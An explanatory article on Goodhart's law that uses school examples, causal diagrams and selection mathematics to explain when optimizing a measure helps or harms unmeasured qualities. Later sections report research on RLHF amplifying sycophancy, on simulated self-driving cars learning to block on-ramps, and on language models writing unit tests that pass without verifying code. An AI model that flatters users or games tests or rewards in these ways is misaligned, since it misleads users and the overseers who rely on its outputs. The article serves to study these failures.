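# When optimizing one measure also improves qualities nobody measured: the causal structures that predict it

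## What it means for a measure to improve something it leaves out

Schools, companies, governments and the engineers who train AI systems all guide their decisions with measures that capture only part of what they want. Optimizing such a measure can worsen the qualities it omits, leave them unchanged or improve them, depending largely on what causes what. Goodhart's law has led many people to expect that these qualities will get worse. The law comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control.

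Suppose a school authority pays schools for high mathematics scores and also wants students to learn science, but doesn't pay for that. The mathematics score is the measure, M, which is the score someone is optimizing. Science learning is an unmeasured quality, Q, which is something people care about that the measure does not include. Schools may well hold science tests, and a researcher needs one to find out what happened to science learning, but the results don't count toward the reward.

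Spillover is the change in an unmeasured quality that optimizing the measure causes. If schools are rewarded on a measure that leaves out science, spillover is benign when science improves and harmful when it gets worse. An improvement caused only by new textbooks that arrived in the same year as the reward is not spillover. Optimization pressure is how strongly someone optimizes the measure. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) expresses it as the fraction of cases kept after selection, so an authority that keeps the top 1% of schools applies more pressure than one that keeps the top half. For an AI model in training, pressure can mean how far training moves the model from its starting point.

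Florida's school grading policy came close to testing the school example. The state graded schools on reading and mathematics and sanctioned those that did not improve, at a time when science carried no such stakes. In *The Impact of High-Stakes Testing on Student Proficiency in Low-Stakes Subjects*, Winters, Greene and Trivitt (2010) tested the worry that schools under pressure take time away from subjects that do not count. They used a regression discontinuity design, which compares schools just on either side of a grading cut-off. Students in the schools closest to sanctions made substantial gains in mathematics, reading and science. The researchers suggested that a failing grade had led to academic changes across the whole school. David Figlio, an economist who had used similar methods, approved of the general approach but told Education Week (2008) that the link to science was "a stretch"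 and that other factors could just as easily be at work. Even if the gain is real, more than one mechanism could explain it. The schools may have become better run, or students who read and calculate better may follow science lessons more easily.

### Correlation and covariance

The table uses invented average scores for five schools to show how the two subjects are related when there is no reward.

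| School | Mathematics | Science | Mathematics minus average | Science minus average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 44 | −10 | −6 | 60 |
| B | 45 | 46 | −5 | −4 | 20 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 55 | 58 | 5 | 8 | 40 |
| E | 60 | 52 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| Average | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 28 |

The covariance is the average of the last column, 28. It is positive when schools above average in one subject tend to be above average in the other, and negative when they tend to be below. Its size depends on the units, so marking science out of 1,000 instead of 100 would multiply it by ten. Dividing the covariance by the standard deviation of each subject (roughly, a school's typical distance from the average) removes the units and gives the correlation, which always lies between −1 and 1. For these schools it is 0.81.

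Real school systems show a similar pattern. In the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, which reports an international test of 15-year-olds, 22 countries and economies scored above the OECD average in science. All of them except Türkiye and the United States also scored above it in mathematics. Yet between 2022 and 2025 the average mathematics score across 35 OECD countries fell by 9 points, while the science average did not change. These results don't come from an experiment, so we can infer little about causes from them, but they show that scores in two subjects can be correlated across countries and still change differently over time.

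### Causal diagrams, selection and intervention

Unlike a correlation, a causal diagram shows which variables affect which others. An arrow from A to B means that changing A changes B, and the absence of an arrow means that A has no direct effect on B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Pouring kerosene into the grill and lighting it with a match would also cook the meat, but it would not move the knob.

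The kerosene is an intervention because it sets the flame from outside, overriding the usual causes. To represent an intervention in the diagram, we delete the arrows that point into the variable it sets, so its effects travel only forward along the remaining arrows.

Two variables can also correlate because a third variable causes both. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training program. Motivated people are more likely to enroll and more likely to find work whether or not they enroll, so comparing participants with everyone else mixes the effect of the program with that of motivation. In the school example, good management could be the third variable, with one arrow to mathematics and another to science.

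The authority can raise its mathematics average in two quite different ways. Suppose it funds only schools D and E. Among funded schools, average mathematics rises from 50 to 57.5 and average science from 50 to 55, although no school teaches anything differently. This is selection, which keeps high-scoring cases from an existing population without altering any of them. What happens to science depends only on the statistical relation between the subjects among the schools available, whatever produced that relation. (Students in schools A, B and C have gained nothing.)

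Alternatively, the authority could mark more generously and add ten points to every mathematics score. The mathematics average would rise to 60 and science would stay at 50. The correlation across the five schools would remain exactly 0.81, so an official who monitored only the correlation would see nothing wrong. Generous marking is an intervention because it changes something in the world. So is hiring better teachers, which might well raise scores in both subjects. The correlation is a poor guide to the effects of an intervention, which depend on the causal arrows.

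In practice, selection often turns into intervention. For example, schools that know about a funding cut-off in advance have a reason to change what they do.

### The four Goodhart effects

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four kinds, building on Scott Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017). To apply their scheme, suppose the authority treats mathematics scores as a proxy for science, so that the goal in their formulas is Q.

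Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for its error. Suppose M = Q + noise, where M is a school's mathematics score, Q is its strength in science, and the noise is normally distributed. Some of the schools with the best mathematics scores are also strong in science, while others had a lucky year or are good only at mathematics. The chosen schools are therefore above average in science, but by less than their mathematics scores suggest. If noise accounts for half the variance of M, schools that score ten points above average on M will be, on average, five points above the mean on Q. This effect can be avoided only by measuring the goal exactly.

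With extremal Goodhart, the ordinary relation between measure and goal no longer holds at extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant give two versions:

- Model insufficiency: someone learned a simplified relation from ordinary cases, and the simplification fails further out. In the formula, M equals Q plus a further term that stays small in ordinary cases and grows important under selection.
- Change in regime: the relation itself differs beyond some threshold a, so that Q = M + x when M is at most a, and Q = M + y when M is above it.

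Among ordinary schools, better mathematics results may go with better science results, while the schools at the top of the mathematics table are specialist academies that hardly teach science. An authority that keeps the top fifth of schools in mathematics would then improve its science results, but one that keeps only the top school would worsen them. Garrabrant's original post gives a geometric version, in which M and Q are correlated and normally distributed, but every point outside a large circle is discarded. Choosing the point with the highest M from a few draws tends to give a high Q too. With enough draws, the chosen point is at the edge of the circle, where M is at its maximum and Q is back at its average of zero.

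In causal Goodhart, the person in charge intervenes to raise the measure in a way that changes or breaks its link with the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three cases by which variable the intervention changes. In one, it changes the measure itself, as when a teacher alters grades without improving learning. In another, it changes a variable through which the goal affects the measure. For example, if learning science makes students fluent with formulas, and that fluency raises their mathematics scores, then drilling formulas raises the scores but may not improve their knowledge of science.

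The intervention can also land on a shared cause, and here Manheim and Garrabrant use a school example of their own. Students take two tests whose scores correlate, partly because some students are better at taking tests. A teacher then trains everyone in test-taking. That skill now explains less of the difference between students, so the correlation between the two tests probably falls. Manheim and Garrabrant note that this does not make the overall outcome worse than before. Both scores may have gone up, even though the relationship between them has weakened and the case counts as a Goodhart effect. (Whether students know more science is a separate matter, since test technique is not science.)

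Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with goals of their own. In one form, an incentive changes what they want: the agent's new goal equals its old goal plus M. A principal who used to care about the school's reputation now also cares about the mathematics score, and looks for causes of the score that the authority forgot, such as who sits the test. Keeping weak students at home on test day raises M without improving anyone's science. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after the story, possibly a legend, of people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones. Agents who know a selection rule in advance can also exploit it without changing any scores. For example, a textbook publisher might supply only schools with wealthy intakes, so that its customers are overrepresented when the authority picks the high scorers.

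### Three structures that could make spillover benign

A push to raise mathematics can help science only if the two are causally connected. If they share a cause, what the school changes to raise mathematics, such as attendance or teacher quality, also raises science. If the measure is itself a cause of the unmeasured quality, students who get better at mathematics learn more science as a result. If the two subjects are complements, teaching more of one makes the other easier or more rewarding to teach, so a school that expands mathematics has reason to expand science as well.

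None of these routes is guaranteed. The measured and unmeasured qualities can be substitutes rather than complements, for example when both need time from a timetable with a fixed number of hours.

### Better than before, and as good as possible

Rewarding mathematics can make science better than it would have been without the reward, but still not as good as it could have been, for instance if the authority had rewarded science directly. In the table, an authority that funds only the school with the best mathematics selects school E, which scores 52 in science. That is above the average of 50 but well below school D's score of 58.

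When regressional Goodhart is the only effect at work, the problem is that the chosen option may fall short of the best one. Garrabrant calls it "by far the most benign" of the four effects and advises choosing the option with the largest proxy value anyway. The proxy will overestimate that option, but it is still better in expectation than options with smaller proxy values. The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that this is not Goodhart's law at all, because the measure was imperfect to begin with and is no worse at high values, and the remaining error is irreducible. This seems right if the question is whether science improved, but the shortfall still matters to an authority that budgets on the assumption that science will rise as far as mathematics did.

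Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, draw a related distinction mathematically. As selection tightens, they track both the correlation between measure and goal among the selected items and the expected value of the goal. When goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation shrinks toward zero while the expected goal keeps rising without limit. An authority that stopped when the correlation faded would therefore stop too early. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign Goodhart. Their "weak" Goodhart means only that the expected goal stays below its maximum, so it can still rise far above its starting point. El-Mhamdi and Hoang give an example in which the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error follows an exponential distribution. Tighter selection raises the expected goal up to a point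 and then has no effect on it.

The reassuring results depend on how the measure's errors are distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied AI models trained on a learned reward, with a penalty for moving far from the original model. If the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are much more common than under a normal distribution, some models can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original, so even the modest claim of "better than before" fails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case, in which the largest errors occur where the goal is lowest and the expected value of the goal falls without limit. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that the Goodhart mechanisms do not prove that every proxy becomes harmful or that more optimization always hurts. The effect depends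 on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

"Before" can also mean before any optimization or before the latest increase in it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes what it calls Goldilocks' law for AI agents that pursue an imperfect proxy for what people want. A sufficiently capable agent brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. But under certain conditions, even a proxy with little information can improve on present performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Somewhere between those extremes, performance on the true goal must start to fall. A school past such a turning point would teach less science with every further increase in the mathematics reward, but could still teach more than it did before the reward existed.

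## Selecting high scorers: the covariance rule and where it breaks

An authority that funds only some schools gives every school a new weight in its averages. If it funds schools D and E from the earlier table, each of those two gets a weight of 2.5 and the other three get 0, so the five weights still average 1. The new science average is the average of weight times science score. Because the weights (w) average 1, subtracting the old science average leaves a covariance:

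change in average Q = average(w × Q) − average(w) × average(Q) = Cov(w, Q)

Multiplying each school's weight minus 1 by its science score minus 50 confirms this. The products are 6, 4, 0, 12 and 3, and their average is 5, which is the rise in science from 50 to 55.

Under pure selection, spillover is benign when Q covaries positively with the weights and harmful when it covaries negatively. (Animal breeders use a related rule, the breeder's equation.) Q can covary positively with the scores but negatively with the weights, even when higher scores always get higher weights, so the rule can mislead people who look only at the scores.

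### AI training as selection among answers

The same arithmetic describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the language model toward answers with high predicted reward. In the ideal case, training affects the answers purely by selection, changing only how often the model gives each answer it could already give.

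Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what this does to any other property of the answers. Fix one prompt, and let:

- y be a possible answer, and π_base(y) the probability that the original, or base, model gives it;
- r(y) be the reward of that answer, which is the measure M;
- g(y) be any other numerical property of the answer, which can stand for Q;
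- β be the optimization pressure.

Training looks for the distribution of answers π that maximizes

average of r under π − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

The second term penalizes drift from the base model, and a larger β weakens the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π_base(y)) over answers drawn from π. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they separate.

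The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its reward:

π_β(y) = π_base(y) × exp(βr(y)) / Z

Here Z, the average of exp(βr) under the base model, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The distribution π_β maximizes the training objective because the objective equals (1/β)[log Z − KL(π‖π_β)], and the KL divergence reaches its minimum, zero, when π = π_β.

Each answer's weight is therefore exp(βr)/Z. The new average of g is the base model's average of g × exp(βr), divided by Z. The old average of g equals itself times the average of exp(βr), divided by Z, since that fraction is 1. Subtracting one from the other gives the theorem:

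change in average g = Cov(g, exp(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken under the base model. When β is small, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr and Z is close to 1, so the change is approximately β·Cov(g, r). Only under this weak pressure does the plain covariance between the property and the reward settle the direction.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged, draw N answers and keep the one with the highest reward. Let U(y) be the share of base-model answers whose reward is no higher than that of y. The chance that y has a higher reward than the other N − 1 answers is U(y)^(N−1), and any of the N draws could be the one kept, so the weight on y is N·U(y)^(N−1). The change in average g is then N·Cov(g, U^(N−1)). Apart from ties, this best-of-N formula is exact, whereas real training algorithms only approximate the ideal solution on which the exponential formula is based.

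Shapira and colleagues applied the theorem to sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. An increase in sycophancy is a harmful spillover. Here g is 1 if the answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Under weak pressure, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. The size of the shift also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the base model's rate of agreement, so sycophancy will barely change in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs.

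To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken belief or a challenge from the user. For each prompt, they scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The sign of the difference in average reward thus predicted whether selecting on the same measure produced harmful or benign spillover.

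The theorem also applies when g is a desirable property. If truthful or well-organized answers are overrepresented among those with high reward, selection makes these qualities more common too. A developer who can detect an undesirable property can offset the effect of selection on it by subtracting a penalty for that property from the reward. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops sycophancy from rising, but it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and a model trained against the detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

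### Two pools with similar correlations

Suppose M and Q are jointly normal, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. The average Q at each M then lies on the straight line Q = 0.5 × M. The top 10% of cases on M are those above 1.28. Their average M is 1.755, so their average Q is half that, 0.88. If the correlation were −0.5, their average Q would be −0.88.

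| Share kept | Average M | Average Q | Correlation among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 1.755 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.18 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | 0.15 |

Here, exponential weights raise the average of M by β and the average of Q by 0.5β, so the weak-pressure formula is exact at any pressure.

Now take a language model whose answers to some prompt come in three kinds. Of these, 70% are ordinary (M = 0, Q = 0), 29% are good (M = 1, Q = 1) and 1% are exploits, which impress the reward model and are bad for the user (M = 3, Q = −2). The covariance between M and Q is 0.14 and the correlation is 0.54, slightly higher than in the normal case. Training with exponential weights gives these results:

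| β | Share of exploits | Average M | Average Q | Current covariance of M and Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 12% | 0.82 | 0.23 | −0.44 |
| 2 | 59% | 2.07 | −0.86 | −1.42 |

The starting covariance was positive and correctly predicted the first step. At β = 2, however, the weak-pressure formula predicts an average Q of 0.56, while the actual value is −0.86. The last column shows why. Shapira and colleagues proved that the rate at which average g changes with β equals the covariance of g and r under the current distribution of answers, not the original one. As exploits become more common, the current covariance shrinks. Average Q peaks when this covariance reaches zero, at a β of about 0.52, and the whole gain is gone by about 0.89.

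This is a small instance of extremal Goodhart, and how soon the harm appears depends on the selection rule. Best-of-N on the same pool raises average Q to 0.71 at N = 7, and average Q first falls below zero at N = 41. Keeping the top 30% of answers gives an average Q of 0.90, while keeping the top 1% leaves only exploits, with an average of −2. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, so it would perform no worse if exploits scored 30 instead of 3, whereas exponential weights would favor exploits at much lower selection pressure.

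Rare high rewards can also turn a harmful spillover into a benign one. Shapira and colleagues construct an example where agreeing answers all have a reward of 1, while correcting answers usually have a reward of 0 and occasionally a much higher one. If 10% of corrections have a reward of 5 and the rest have 0, the average correction has a reward of only 0.5, so weak pressure increases sycophancy. At β = 0.5, however, the average of exp(βr) is 2.12 for corrections and 1.65 for agreement, so sycophancy falls below its starting level.

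### Light and heavy tails

Most mathematical work on Goodhart's law writes the measure as M = G + error, where G is the goal and corresponds to Q. Any two variables fit this equation, since the error is defined as M − G, so any conclusions must come from assumptions about the error. The simplest assumption is that the error is independent of the goal.

If the error is independent of the goal G, keeping only the cases that score above a threshold can't lower the average G. A case passes if its error exceeds the threshold minus G, and a higher G can only make that easier. A case's expected weight therefore never decreases as G increases, so the covariance between weight and G can't be negative. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, also conclude that selection with independent error is never worse in expectation than a random choice. Independence alone doesn't determine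 how much of the benefit survives strong selection, which depends on the tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare.

Suppose goal and error are both standard normal, and their sum for a given case is 8. A split of 4 and 4 is almost nine million times as likely as a split of 8 and 0, because a single very extreme value is improbable. Cases with very high scores therefore tend to have large values of both. Suppose instead that both have heavy tails, with probability densities that fall as the fourth power of size from a minimum of 1. For a total of 100, a split of 99 and 1 is about 400,000 times as likely as an even one. The highest scores then come almost entirely from the goal or almost entirely from the error, and if one has a heavier tail, it produces most of them.

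Kwa and Thomas state two results that follow this pattern. If the error's upper tail is lighter than an exponential distribution's, as a normal error's is, and the goal has no ceiling, the expected goal grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the error is heavy-tailed, and sufficiently more so than the goal, the expected goal returns to its original average. They call the second outcome catastrophic because selection has achieved nothing, although the goal is no lower than before.

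An exponential error is on the border between these cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang attribute the plateau they found there to the distribution's lack of memory, which means that if the error exceeds a threshold, its expected excess is the same however high the threshold is. For example, suppose the goal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error averages 0.1. Keeping the top 10% raises the average goal from 0.50 to 0.90, and keeping only the top 1% or 0.01% also gives 0.90.

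With the same bounded goal and a heavy-tailed, power-law error, the expected goal first rises as the threshold rises, then falls back to its starting value. Along the way, the correlation between goal and measure among the top scorers turns negative. A case with a low goal needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law larger errors overshoot by more, so among the cases that pass, those with the lowest goals tend to have the highest scores.

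If the goal follows a power law and its tail is heavier than the error's, the correlation between goal and measure among top scorers approaches 1, so the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. If the error has the heavier tail, the measure eventually becomes less reliable, but sometimes only under very strict selection. In one example, the noise was 1/256 the size of the signal, and the decline began only when selection kept about one case in four million.

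El-Mhamdi and Hoang also use their results to suggest how selective one can be. With heavy-tailed error, they suggest keeping a fraction of cases no smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between measure and goal over all cases. A correlation of 0.9 then permits keeping about the top half and a correlation of 0.99 the top 14%, while keeping only the top 1% requires 0.99995. Their rule for normal error permits much stricter selection. At a correlation of 0.99, one can select roughly one case in 50 billion before the measure stops being informative. These are rough rules taken from limiting formulas, but they differ so much that the correlation is of little use for choosing a cut-off unless one also knows the tails of the error.

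### When the error depends on the goal

Kwa and Thomas doubt that the error is independent of the goal in practice. They expect ambitious plans to have larger effects but also to be harder to evaluate, and so to have larger errors. Sometimes the dependence helps, since a very good proof may be easier to check than a mediocre argument. They add that training differs from selecting high scorers because training algorithms have their own biases.

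Majka and El-Mhamdi drop the assumption of independence. They distinguish four outcomes, including the benign and weak ones introduced earlier.

| Outcome | What happens as selection tightens |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart | The correlation among selected cases stays positive and the expected goal approaches its maximum |
| Benign | That correlation goes to zero but the expected goal still approaches its maximum |
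| Weak | The expected goal stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | The expected goal falls to its minimum |

In the earlier paper, El-Mhamdi and Hoang use "weak" for a near-zero correlation among top scorers and "strong" for a negative one. A power-law error with a bounded goal is strong in that sense but weak in the newer one, because the goal only returns to its average. The pool with 1% exploits is strong in the newer sense, because keeping only the very top scorers leaves answers with the lowest Q available.

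In the main case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyze, goal and error are jointly normal. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. They prove that for a high threshold m, the expected goal among selected cases is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c)

This coefficient, Cov(G, M)/Var(M), is the slope of the ordinary regression line that predicts the goal from the measure. Since M = G + error, Cov(G, M) is the variance of G plus its covariance with the error, a + c, and Var(M) is a + b + 2c. For jointly normal variables, the regression line gives the average goal at every value of M, and the average M among cases above a high threshold is only slightly more than the threshold.

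If c is zero and the variances are equal, the slope is one half, as in the earlier school example. With a = 2 and b = 1, the slope is 0.67 when c = 0, 0.75 when c = −0.5, and 1.33 when c = −1.2. A slope of 1.33 means the goal rises by more than the measure. This is possible because the measure understates the cases with the highest goals, so any case that still scores well must be even better than its score.

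Their condition that the goal varies more than the error guarantees a positive slope. Without it, selection can do unlimited harm even when the variables are normally distributed. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, so the goal falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point on the measure. The starting covariance is also negative in this case, so checking it would have given a warning.

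The slope also explains how the correlation can vanish while the goal keeps rising. The correlation among the selected cases depends on how much the goal changes along the regression line within the group, relative to how widely cases scatter around that line. As the threshold m rises, normal tails become so thin that nearly all the selected cases lie just above it. The spread of M within the group shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/m while the scatter around the line stays the same, so the correlation falls. The group's average M still rises with the threshold, and the average goal rises with it. In the first table above, the correlation falls from 0.50 to 0.15 while average Q rises from 0 to 1.68.

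Their second case shows strong Goodhart. The goal follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be largest where the goal is smallest. If the error's density falls as the cube of its size, the expected goal among cases scoring above 100 is about one ten-thousandth. If the density falls as the fourth power, giving a lighter tail, the expected goal is about one millionth. A lighter tail helps when the error is independent of the goal but can make things worse when it is not, so dependence seems to matter at least as much as the tails do.

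The error can depend on the goal even when its mean and variance do not. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's worst case, where the expected goal falls without limit, the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail gets heavier as the goal gets worse. They also simulated a system that recommends content to a user, with a measure that underestimated how readily the user becomes addicted. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the goal, while the one with the highest measure scored 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider this toy simulation compelling evidence about real systems, but it does show that a high correlation offers little protection when the designer picks the single top scorer.

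### What a known correlation can guarantee

A correlation does give a guarantee if something limits how far selection moves. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) studies AI agents that learn by maximizing a proxy for the true reward, the one their designers want. The comparison point is a reference policy, an existing way of acting such as typical human driving. A proxy counts as correlated if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. The paper defines reward hacking as what happens when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than under the reference policy.

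Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found the exact worst case in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, and it can be derived from the covariance rule alone. Let w be how often the new policy produces a given situation and action, divided by how often the reference policy does. The variance of w is the chi-squared divergence D, a standard measure of drift. Let M be the proxy and Q the true reward, both in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let ρ be their correlation. The gains in M and Q are their respective covariances with w.

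Now split Q into a part that follows the proxy and a remainder R, which has a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation with M:

Q = ρM + √(1 − ρ²) × R

The gain in Q is therefore ρ times the gain in M, plus √(1 − ρ²) times the covariance of w with R. That last covariance is unknown, but the drift limits it. The gain in M uses up an amount of D equal to its own square, so at worst the covariance with R is minus the square root of what is left. This gives

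gain in Q ≥ ρ × (gain in M) − √(1 − ρ²) × √(D − (gain in M)²)

The guaranteed gain is positive if the gain in M exceeds √((1 − ρ²)D). Laidlaw and colleagues' earlier bound is somewhat looser but becomes positive at the same threshold.

For a normally distributed M, the formula guarantees a gain in Q under strict selection only if the correlation is high. Keeping the top 10% raises M by 1.755 standard deviations and gives a D of 9. With a correlation of 0.5, Q could then fall by as much as 1.23 standard deviations, although it would rise by 0.88 if Q and M were jointly normal. The correlation must exceed 0.81 to guarantee any gain, or 0.96 if selection keeps only the top 1%. Weaker selection is much safer. With exponential weights and β = 0.5, the threshold is only 0.35, and a correlation of 0.5 guarantees a gain of at least 0.09 standard deviations.

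The pool with three kinds of answers is a worst case of this sort. At β = 0.5, the formula guarantees that Q gains at least 0.09 standard deviations, and Q gains exactly that. At β = 1, the formula allows a loss of up to 0.08, and Q loses 0.08.

This derivation also suggests why a chi-squared penalty can work where a KL penalty fails. The change in Q is a covariance with the weights, and a chi-squared penalty limits that change by limiting the variance of the weights. The KL divergence grows much more slowly when a few weights become enormous, which is why the KL penalty fails in Kwa and colleagues' heavy-tailed models.

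In a traffic simulation, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded self-driving cars for average speed when the true aim was to shorten commutes. The cars learned to block highway on-ramps, which kept the highway moving but left other drivers stuck. The true reward (in thousands) fell from −2.28 under the reference policy to −57.38. With a chi-squared penalty on drift from the reference policy, it improved to −1.15, close to the −0.93 of a policy trained on the true reward itself. Optimizing the proxy without a penalty also did worse than the reference policy in the four other environments tested. These comparisons somewhat overstate the penalty's benefit, because they show its best-performing strength, and finding that strength required access to the true reward.

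The guarantee also requires knowing ρ, which means measuring the true reward on at least a sample of the reference policy's behavior. Liu and colleagues instead tried several values and chose the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for a simulation of insulin dosing. They note that when the true correlation is unknown, it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

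The bound also applies only if the new policy keeps to behavior that the reference policy sometimes produces. For behavior the reference policy never produces, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward can be. For example, human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on an on-ramp, so a designer would learn almost nothing from records of ordinary driving about what happens when cars do.

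## Three causal diagrams behind the same correlation

Unlike selection, an intervention can have quite different effects in systems that produce identical data.

Let M again be a school's mathematics score and Q its science learning. Both are normally distributed and measured from their averages, and every e is independent noise. Here are three ways the two could be connected:

- Shared cause: M = C + e1 and Q = C + e2, where C, e1 and e2 each have a variance of 1. C might be how well the school is run.
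- M causes Q: M has a variance of 2, and Q = 0.5M + e, where e has a variance of 1.5. Students who are good at mathematics follow science lessons more easily.
- Q causes M: Q has a variance of 2, and M = 0.5Q + e, where e has a variance of 1.5. Science lessons give students practice with formulas, which raises their mathematics scores.

With a shared cause, M and Q each have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2, and their covariance is the variance of C, which is 1. If M causes Q, the variance of Q is 0.25 × 2 + 1.5 = 2 and the covariance is 0.5 × 2 = 1. Swapping the letters gives the same numbers when Q causes M. The correlation is 0.5 in all three cases. Averages, variances and covariance determine a joint normal distribution, so no amount of data on M and Q alone could distinguish the systems. If the noise is not normal, its shape sometimes reveals the causal direction. In all three systems, keeping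 the top 10% of schools on M raises the average M by 2.48 and the average Q by 1.24.

Interventions give different results:

| Variable raised by 1 | Shared cause | M causes Q | Q causes M |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, directly | M +1, Q 0 | M +1, Q +0.5 | M +1, Q 0 |
| Q, directly | M 0, Q +1 | M 0, Q +1 | M +0.5, Q +1 |
| C | M +1, Q +1 | no C | no C |

An official who fitted a regression line to the data would expect science scores to rise by half a point for each extra point in mathematics. That is correct if M causes Q. If C causes both, raising M directly does nothing for science, but raising C adds a full point in science for each point it adds in mathematics. If Q causes M, a school that gains one point in mathematics by teaching more science has gained two points in science. A correlation can therefore understate spillover as well as overstate it.

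### Parents, children and siblings

A measure is a parent of Q if it causes Q, a child if Q causes it, and a sibling if the two share a cause. It is disconnected if their correlation is a coincidence.

Raising a parent measure improves Q if Q's other causes don't change. Income, for example, is a parent of happiness, though extra money may add less to the happiness of someone who already has plenty. People who keep pursuing income may also give up free time and friendships, which are parents of happiness too. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* draws a causal diagram for an old story about Soviet nail factories. In the story, the economic value of the nails depended on their number, size and strength. The authorities judged factories only on the number, so the factories made huge quantities of tiny, useless nails.

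In the school example, crowding out can occur if M causes Q but science also depends on laboratory hours L, so that Q = 0.5M + 0.8L + e. If each extra point in mathematics takes half an hour from laboratory work, the science score rises by only 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 points. It stays the same if each point takes 0.625 hours and falls if each takes more. Similarly, a drug can help patients by improving a measure and still harm them by another route, which is one form of what medical statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

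Few test scores are strictly parents of Q. Students follow physics lessons more easily because they can do algebra, and their exam mark adds nothing to that. The skill causes both the mark and the science learning (Q), so the mark is a sibling of Q. The diagram in which M causes Q fits a mathematics score only as long as the score rises because the skill improves.

When a measure is an effect of Q, improving the measure helps only if the change acts on Q or on one of its causes. A town that tests its water for a few common contaminants can get better results by cleaning the water, or by testing instead for chemicals that are rarely present, which leaves the water no cleaner. People stop improving Q once shortcuts like this become easier than improving it.

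Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023), in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction*, analyze a simple case of a child measure used as an incentive. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. For example, X1 could be training, Y research ability and X2 the strength of a recommendation letter. The equations are Y = X1 + noise and X2 = αY + noise, and the institution rewards only X2. People can add a1 to X1 and a2 directly to X2, which takes effort a1² + a2². This raises X2 by αa1 + a2, so for any fixed effort they do best when a1/a2 = α. If the effort is 1, Y improves by α/√(1 + α²), out of a possible 1. This is 0.10 when α = 0.1, 0.71 when α = 1 and 0.95 when α = 3. A child measure can therefore be a very good incentive if it responds strongly to the quality and people can't easily change it in other ways. Yan and colleagues suggest that recommendation letters may be like this, since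 applicants can't easily alter a letter except by doing better research.

An employer who hires people on the basis of a test is using a sibling measure. The relevant skills raise both the test result and later performance in the job, so training in those skills improves both. If the questions leak, candidates can raise their results by memorizing answers, which does nothing for their work. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) has an example from AI coding, where developers often use unit tests, small automatic checks that part of a program works. Careful development normally produces both correct code and good tests, but a language model told to add tests can write ones that pass without taking that care. The tests are then no sign that the code is correct. (Tests can also improve code by exposing bugs, but only if they fail when the code is wrong.)

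A disconnected measure correlates with Q only by coincidence. Pirates have become rarer over the past two centuries while the world has warmed, but recruiting more pirates would not cool it. Pushing on a disconnected measure doesn't improve Q, and selecting on it won't help with new cases either, because there is no reason for the correlation to continue.

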